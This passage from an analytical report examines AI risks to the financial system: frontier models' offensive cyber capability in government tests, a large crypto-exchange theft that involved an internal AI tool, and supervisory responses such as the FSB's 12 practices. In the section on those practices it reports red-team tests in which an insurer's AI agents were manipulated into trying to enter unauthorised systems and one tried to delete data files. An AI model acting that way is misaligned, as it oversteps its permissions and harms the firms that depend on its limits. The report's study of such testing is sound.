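Their main evidence on what Mythos can do comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models on 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, the model has to find a flaw the testers planted and use it to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded in 68.6% of attempts at the expert level, more than any model before it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, reached 71.4%. The institute also gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos was the first to take over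 the whole network, and GPT-5.5 also did so, though neither succeeded every time.

The gap between the two scores is too small to mean much. It matters more that a second company caught up within weeks, which suggests that holding back one dangerous model gives defenders little extra time. Because the test used a simulated company network rather than a real bank, the results do not show how often such an attack would get past a bank's security team.

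Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that attempting an attack of this length would cost about $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. Only Mythos and GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in the institute's simulation, so a cheaper attempt may not succeed. But prices fall and cheap models improve, so the low figure is a fair guide to where costs are heading.

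About a month after the announcement, Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, asked for a briefing on the weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. Anthropic was to brief leading finance ministries and central banks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Anthropic had said that the model found thousands of severe flaws across all the major operating systems and web browsers. Only about 40 organisations had access to it then, including Amazon, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access for the time being. The authorities therefore had to rely on a private company to tell them about weaknesses in banks' software, although JPMorgan could use the model to look for them itself.

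### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

Hernández de Cos's point in Mumbai that an attacker needs only one way in is based on the same Bulletin. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that if AI makes it easier to find a way in, attackers can gain even when defenders adopt AI equally fast.

As a rough illustration, suppose a bank has 1,000 systems, each with a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%, so even a very careful bank can still be open to attack. But if the bank scans its systems with AI and cuts the chance for each to 0.01%, the overall figure falls below 10%. The asymmetry raises the standard that defenders have to meet, but that standard is still achievable. The argument also leaves out an advantage for defenders, which is that a repaired flaw is closed to every attacker as long as everyone installs the repair.

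Aldasoro and colleagues make the outcome depend on three conditions: access to the best models, computing power and incentives.

Mythos went to chosen partners in April, which gave some defenders an advantage. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement. But a list of 40 organisations leaves out nearly all of the world's banks, and a small bank that runs old software from an obscure supplier cannot rely on anyone else to check that software.

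Defenders spend more on computing power than attackers do, because they must monitor their systems continuously while an attacker pays only for each attempt. A large bank can easily afford this, but a small one may not be able to and may then depend even more on a big cloud company for its security. This is a sensible response to cyber risk, but it can add to concentration risk.

The weak incentive for firms to look for software flaws is the hardest problem to fix. A firm that finds a flaw in widely used software bears the whole cost of the search, but every user benefits, so firms probably search too little. Criminals don't have this problem because they keep what they steal. Companies have long paid outside researchers to report flaws, but most of these schemes are now cutting their rewards.

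The data so far do not show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Researchers and companies published about ten critical software flaws a day in 2022–25 and almost twenty a day in the seven weeks after 1 April 2026. The rise could mean that defenders are finding flaws before criminals do, or that there is more to attack, and Aldasoro and colleagues warn that the count also grows with the software industry. Shares in several cyber security firms fell after the Mythos announcement. Investors may have thought the firms' products were obsolete, or expected companies to defend themselves with the new models.

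Attackers probably have the advantage for now against institutions with old software and no early access to the best AI models. Large banks that quickly find and fix flaws in their software may well become safer than before, but they are still at risk if they share a payment system or a supplier with slower institutions.

### Fraud

Fraud relies on deceiving people, so repairing software does not stop it. A clerk who gets a call from someone who sounds like the finance director, asking for an urgent transfer, needs a rule requiring her to call back on a known number and a manager who will not be angry when she does. AI helps banks as well as fraudsters, since banks use it to spot unusual payments.

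It is hard to measure how much fraud AI has added. Victims can report what they lost and how someone tricked them, but they seldom know whether software wrote the email or produced the voice, so AI's share cannot be isolated from total losses. Aldasoro and colleagues make a similar point about data breaches: records cover the type of incident better than the tools used, because attackers don't disclose their methods. In the figures they cite, reported breaches jumped in 2025, but the share in which a person's action played a part had fallen, so the figures do not suggest that trickery is becoming the dominant method.

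Most fraud also harms customers one at a time, and it can ruin them without preventing a bank from making payments. It becomes a systemic risk only if it deceives someone who controls very large sums, or if it frightens enough depositors into withdrawing their money at once.

### The Binance theft of October 2026

On or about 29 October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

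The attackers had spent months getting into Binance's systems. Binance says they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). These steps helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026).

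Most of this did not need AI. Con artists can stage a job interview without it, although AI might have made the recruiters more convincing. Hackers were tampering with software that programmers download long before language models existed. The thieves then moved the money in thousands of transactions that seemed automated, which an ordinary script can do.

The victim's internal AI tool was the only element of the theft that could not have been involved ten years earlier. The case therefore supports the BIS's 2024 warning that a firm's own AI systems give attackers a new target. It gives much weaker support to the fear that criminals will use AI as a weapon. The tool's role also does not prove that the theft depended on it, because the attackers had months to work and a way into engineers' laptops, and might have found another route.

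The theft was enormous, but there is little sign that the damage spread. Binance said that by 31 October, two days later, it had replaced 98% of the affected token assets. A bank that lost $6.3 billion overnight might not be able to do the same, and its depositors would have good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

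## What supervisors and regulators need to do

A bank can repair its own software and arrange a second supplier, but it cannot find out which models its competitors rely on. Supervisors can find out by asking every bank. In his Frankfurt speech, Carstens spent longer on what supervisors would need to do this than on the risks themselves.

### Carstens's requests

Carstens first asked whether supervisors had the resources for their growing workload "and who should pay the bill". He said they needed enough funding and independence to hire good people and equip them with modern technology. He suggested that countries might have to rethink how they pay for supervision, and mentioned industry levies as one option.

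He then asked supervisors to keep up with how banks use AI and to look for ways to use it in their own work. He expected most agencies to be short of the necessary skills, so he wanted them to hire and train people in data science, model development and model validation (independently checking that a model does what its users think it does).

He also wanted supervisors to work with competition, privacy and security authorities, because many of the new risks fall outside a bank supervisor's traditional remit. For example, a bank supervisor usually cannot stop a cloud company from charging customers to move their data elsewhere, but a competition authority might be able to.

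Finally, he asked supervisors in different countries to build tools together, so that they could share the cost and learn from one another. The largest global banks' cross-border claims had grown by 59% since 2013, to more than €25 trillion, so no country could supervise these banks well alone. He offered the BIS Innovation Hub as a model.

The request for staff has proved the hardest to meet. The BIS had already conceded in its 2024 chapter that public institutions often cannot match private salaries for the best AI specialists. In June 2025, Carstens still sensed that authorities were falling behind, and in June 2026 the Bank of Mexico, which he once governed, warned about regulators' limited capacity. A levy would help because the firms that create the risk would pay for supervising it, and supervisors would not have to compete with schools and hospitals for public money. But it would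 not increase the number of data scientists, and the firms would have a reason to lobby to keep it small.

### Buying AI or building it

A central bank that wants to use AI can buy a ready-made model or develop its own. Buying is usually cheaper at first, but the BIS warned that central banks would see less of how a bought model works and would depend on the same few companies as everyone else. Developing one takes computing power, data and staff who are hard to hire. Commercial data suppliers have also raised their prices and tightened their terms.

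A supervisor who buys the same model as the banks may also share their blind spots. If a bank's model misses one in ten of the loans that will go bad, and the supervisor checks them with an equally good model whose mistakes are independent, both models miss only one bad loan in a hundred. If the supervisor uses the same model on the same data, both miss one in ten, so the check catches no more bad loans. In general, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each model's chance of missing a bad loan and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. At a correlation of 0.5, the share is 5.5%. Buying from a different company may not lower ρ enough, because Ross and colleagues found correlated trades among models from different developers.

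To address the cost problem, the BIS proposed a "community of practice", as did Carstens. Central banks could buy data jointly, train staff together, publish their code and share models they have already adapted to their work. This makes obvious sense for a small central bank. But if every supervisor relied on the same shared model, a flaw in it could hide the same danger in every country.

The case for sharing data is stronger. In Project Aurora, the Innovation Hub created artificial payment records containing simulated money laundering and tested how well different methods could find it. Machine learning beat the fixed rules that most countries use. It did especially well when the records of several banks or countries were pooled, because a launderer can split payments so that each bank sees only an innocent-looking part.

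AI will probably help supervisors less with crises than with money laundering. The BIS pointed out that crises are rare and differ from one another, which leaves a model little to learn from. Banks' models have the same weakness. Hernández de Cos (2024), speaking as chair of the Basel Committee in *Managing AI in banking*, observed that nobody had yet seen how AI performs across a full financial cycle of boom and bust. He thought the difficulties were manageable if authorities adapted and worked together. But even a well-staffed validation team can test a model only on past crises and hypothetical ones.

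### What authorities can measure

Supervisors have only partly met Carstens's request that they follow how banks use AI. For *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the FSB surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on who was using AI, but they knew much less about the dangers.

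| Danger | What authorities did to monitor it |
|---|---|
| Dependence on suppliers | Many asked firms whether they used outside AI models, but only a few asked how critical these were |
| Correlated behaviour | A few looked for signs of it in markets, or asked firms how they ranked the risk |
| Cyber attacks | Many collected reports of incidents in general, which makes those involving AI hard to pick out |
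| Faulty models, poor data and weak governance | Many asked firms how they managed these, but few had issued guidance specific to AI |

Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often. Most of the surveys were voluntary, so firms with something to hide could opt out. Answers to even simple questions are hard to compare. When banks adapt a model they bought, for example, some report it as bought and others as their own. Many AI suppliers are also outside financial authorities' remit, so supervisors have to learn about them from the suppliers' customers.

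Public sources fill only some of the gaps. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, far more often than any of the financial authorities, but its survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly. The biggest American banks have filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications over ten years, but these filings are evidence of the banks' own inventions and give little information about which AI systems they rely on.

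The gap on correlated behaviour is the most serious because supervisors are least likely to notice this danger when they examine banks one at a time. In the earlier example of thirty institutions, each one sells on one day in ten, whether it decides alone or follows a shared model half the time. Supervisors who examined each institution separately would find the same unremarkable record in both cases. The difference appears only when someone compares the records by date. If all thirty sell together on one day in twenty, a supervisor with everyone's daily data has about a 95% chance of seeing this within 60 trading days, while an annual survey would miss it.

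Banks selling at the same time would not prove that a shared model was the cause, since they may all be reacting to the same bad news. Some authorities told the FSB that they struggled to separate AI's part in correlated trading from other factors. Supervisors could have every large bank run its models on the same hypothetical shock and compare the outputs, much as they already stress-test banks' capital. This would directly measure how similar the models' outputs are under stress, when similarity matters most, though not how much the banks' staff would defer to them.

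### The FSB's 12 practices

In June 2026 the FSB moved from monitoring to advice. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) offered financial institutions 12 practices. Four cover governing AI across the whole organisation, for example by making the board responsible for it. The other eight cover individual uses of AI, from the first risk assessment through data, testing and human oversight to security and suppliers. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version came out on 15 October with more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers.

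In one FSB example, an institution begins using an AI agent for simple office tasks. It bans the agent from financial transactions until after more testing, and reviewers try to persuade the agent to exceed its limits. Such tests can reveal real problems. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and that one tried to delete data files.

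In another example, an insurer asks a language model to set out the steps behind its answers. The insurer knows that the model may have reached an answer by a different route, so qualified staff check everything and nothing the model writes goes straight to customers. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on staff being willing to overrule the model, and the experiment that the ESRB's advisers cited suggests that people often don't.

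The practices deal best with mistakes inside a single institution. They also cover cyber risk and dependence on suppliers, but they approach suppliers one bank at a time. A bank that uses AI for something important should have an exit plan, which might be another supplier or a return to manual work. If thirty banks use the same cloud company and all name the same competitor as their fallback, each plan looks sound on its own, but the competitor may not have capacity for all thirty at once. The FSB suggests joint exercises with suppliers, which could expose this problem.

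None of the 12 practices is about whether a bank's model acts like its competitors' models, so a bank could follow all of them and still sell on the same day as everyone else. The FSB also did not write the practices for the newest cyber threats. In its press release on the draft, the FSB (2026) said it had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier models (the most capable ones), although some would help. The draft appeared two months after the announcement of Claude Mythos.

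### Powers over suppliers

Banks have little influence over a cloud company that has thousands of other customers. The EU and Britain have therefore given financial authorities some direct power over suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European authorities designate a technology company as critical to finance, inspect it and recommend changes. In Britain, the Treasury designates critical companies, and financial regulators can then set rules for them.

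These laws address concentration risk, and they apply directly to companies that the FSB's practices affect only through their customers. The first European list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The four companies on Britain's list all sell cloud computing. Starting with cloud providers is reasonable because their failures affect banks quickly and many AI models run on the same few clouds. But if banks come to depend on a particular model for important decisions, its developer may become as critical as a cloud provider.

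European regulators' powers over suppliers are weakest when a supplier refuses to change. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend their use of the supplier. This threat is hard to carry out because, for banks that run their main systems on the supplier's computers, the order could do as much harm as the outage it was meant to prevent. Even if suppliers complied fully, this would not reduce correlated behaviour.

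### Cyber rules and trading halts

The BIS's Financial Stability Institute, which supports supervisors around the world, found in September 2026 that authorities have mostly responded to AI-assisted attacks by strengthening existing cyber rules instead of writing new ones for AI. This is probably right, because a bank needs working backups and prompt repairs whether a person or a model found the flaw. AI mainly changes the speed of attacks, so authorities should closely review any deadlines in the existing rules. A month to install a repair may have been tolerable when attackers needed weeks to exploit a flaw, but it is far too long if a model can do it in a day.

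This approach works less well for correlated behaviour, because regulators have no established rule on it to strengthen. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has asked whether markets need AI equivalents of circuit breakers, the rules that stop trading when prices fall too far. On American exchanges, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops share trading for 15 minutes. An AI equivalent might limit how much an automated system can sell in an hour, or hand its decisions to a person once prices have dropped by a set amount. In Kohli's simulation, a cap on how many agents could trade at once was among the changes that cut extreme losses, which gives the idea some support.

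Trading halts can also make a sell-off worse, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it stopped trading on two days out of four. An AI system that has learned where the limit lies could sell very quickly before prices reach it. Limits on individual systems may avoid some of this if the thresholds differ and stay secret. Neither kind of rule would do much about a run on deposits or a refusal to lend, because these do not happen on an exchange.

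### Soft law, principles and who has to comply

Apart from the supplier laws and national cyber rules, most of this is voluntary. In Frankfurt, Carstens defended soft law as a good balance of technical expertise, speed, flexibility and political accountability. The flexibility includes letting countries go beyond the agreed minimum. He was talking about Basel III and did not apply the argument to AI.

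The argument carries over only in part, because countries can turn a Basel standard into binding rules, whereas the FSB calls its 12 practices a "menu" and says they are not meant to be an international standard. The practices may still affect how banks are supervised, since a supervisor can ask a bank why it does not follow them. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's briefing, expects them to influence supervisors and advises institutions to measure themselves against them.

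The FSB took only four months to turn its draft into a final text. By contrast, the first Basel III rules date from 2010, and in 2024 Carstens was still urging countries to finish implementing the package. The FSB could probably move faster because its text is not binding.

Political accountability is a better argument, since elected governments should decide how much risk their own banks may take. But it may not be enough. Carstens himself warned that regulators may ignore the benefits that good rules bring to other countries, or lower their requirements to help their own banks compete. Regulators face the same temptation with AI, and voluntary practices don't remove it.

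The industry favours the voluntary approach. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, responded to the FSB's consultation in July. It asked for a principles-based approach that is proportionate to the risk and technology-neutral, and did not want the practices or case studies to become prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). Associations of American, German and Spanish banks also responded (FSB, *Summary of document history*, 2026).

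There is a good case for this. A rule written in 2023 for chatbots would barely have covered agents that act on their own, and a small lender that uses AI to summarise documents doesn't need the same controls as a bank that trades with it. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee behind the practices and favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman*. Lighter oversight could also free scarce staff for the uses that matter more. But a use that is low-risk at each bank can still matter when hundreds of banks share it. For example, if traders at many banks rely on the same tool to summarise the news, one mistaken summary could mislead them all.

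Principles can also be too vague to enforce. Six of the 12 draft practices use "appropriate" or "appropriately", and a bank and its supervisor may disagree about what is appropriate without either being clearly wrong.

Critics can also object that the practices apply to banks rather than to the companies that make the models. The FSB accepts that banks often cannot see what data a supplier trained its model on or how the model works. It advises them to ask for more information, test the model, restrict its use or, if nothing else works, do without it. A large bank may get answers, but a small one probably won't, and the FSB itself points out that doing without AI may leave the small bank worse at catching fraud. The bank stays accountable for a model it did not build and cannot fully inspect, which gives it a reason to be careful, but only the developer can fix the model.

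Principles are enough to guide how a bank governs its own models, since the bank knows its business better than a regulator does and bears much of the loss if it is wrong. But supervisors need compulsory reporting to measure what banks have in common. They can add up reports from thirty banks only if all thirty use the same definitions and reporting dates, and no bank has much reason to agree these with its competitors voluntarily. Authorities could require a short return listing which models a bank uses for important decisions, who supplies them, which cloud they run on, and how much the bank lets them do without a person. This would be a modest burden, and it would not require authorities to prescribe how a bank builds or runs its AI.
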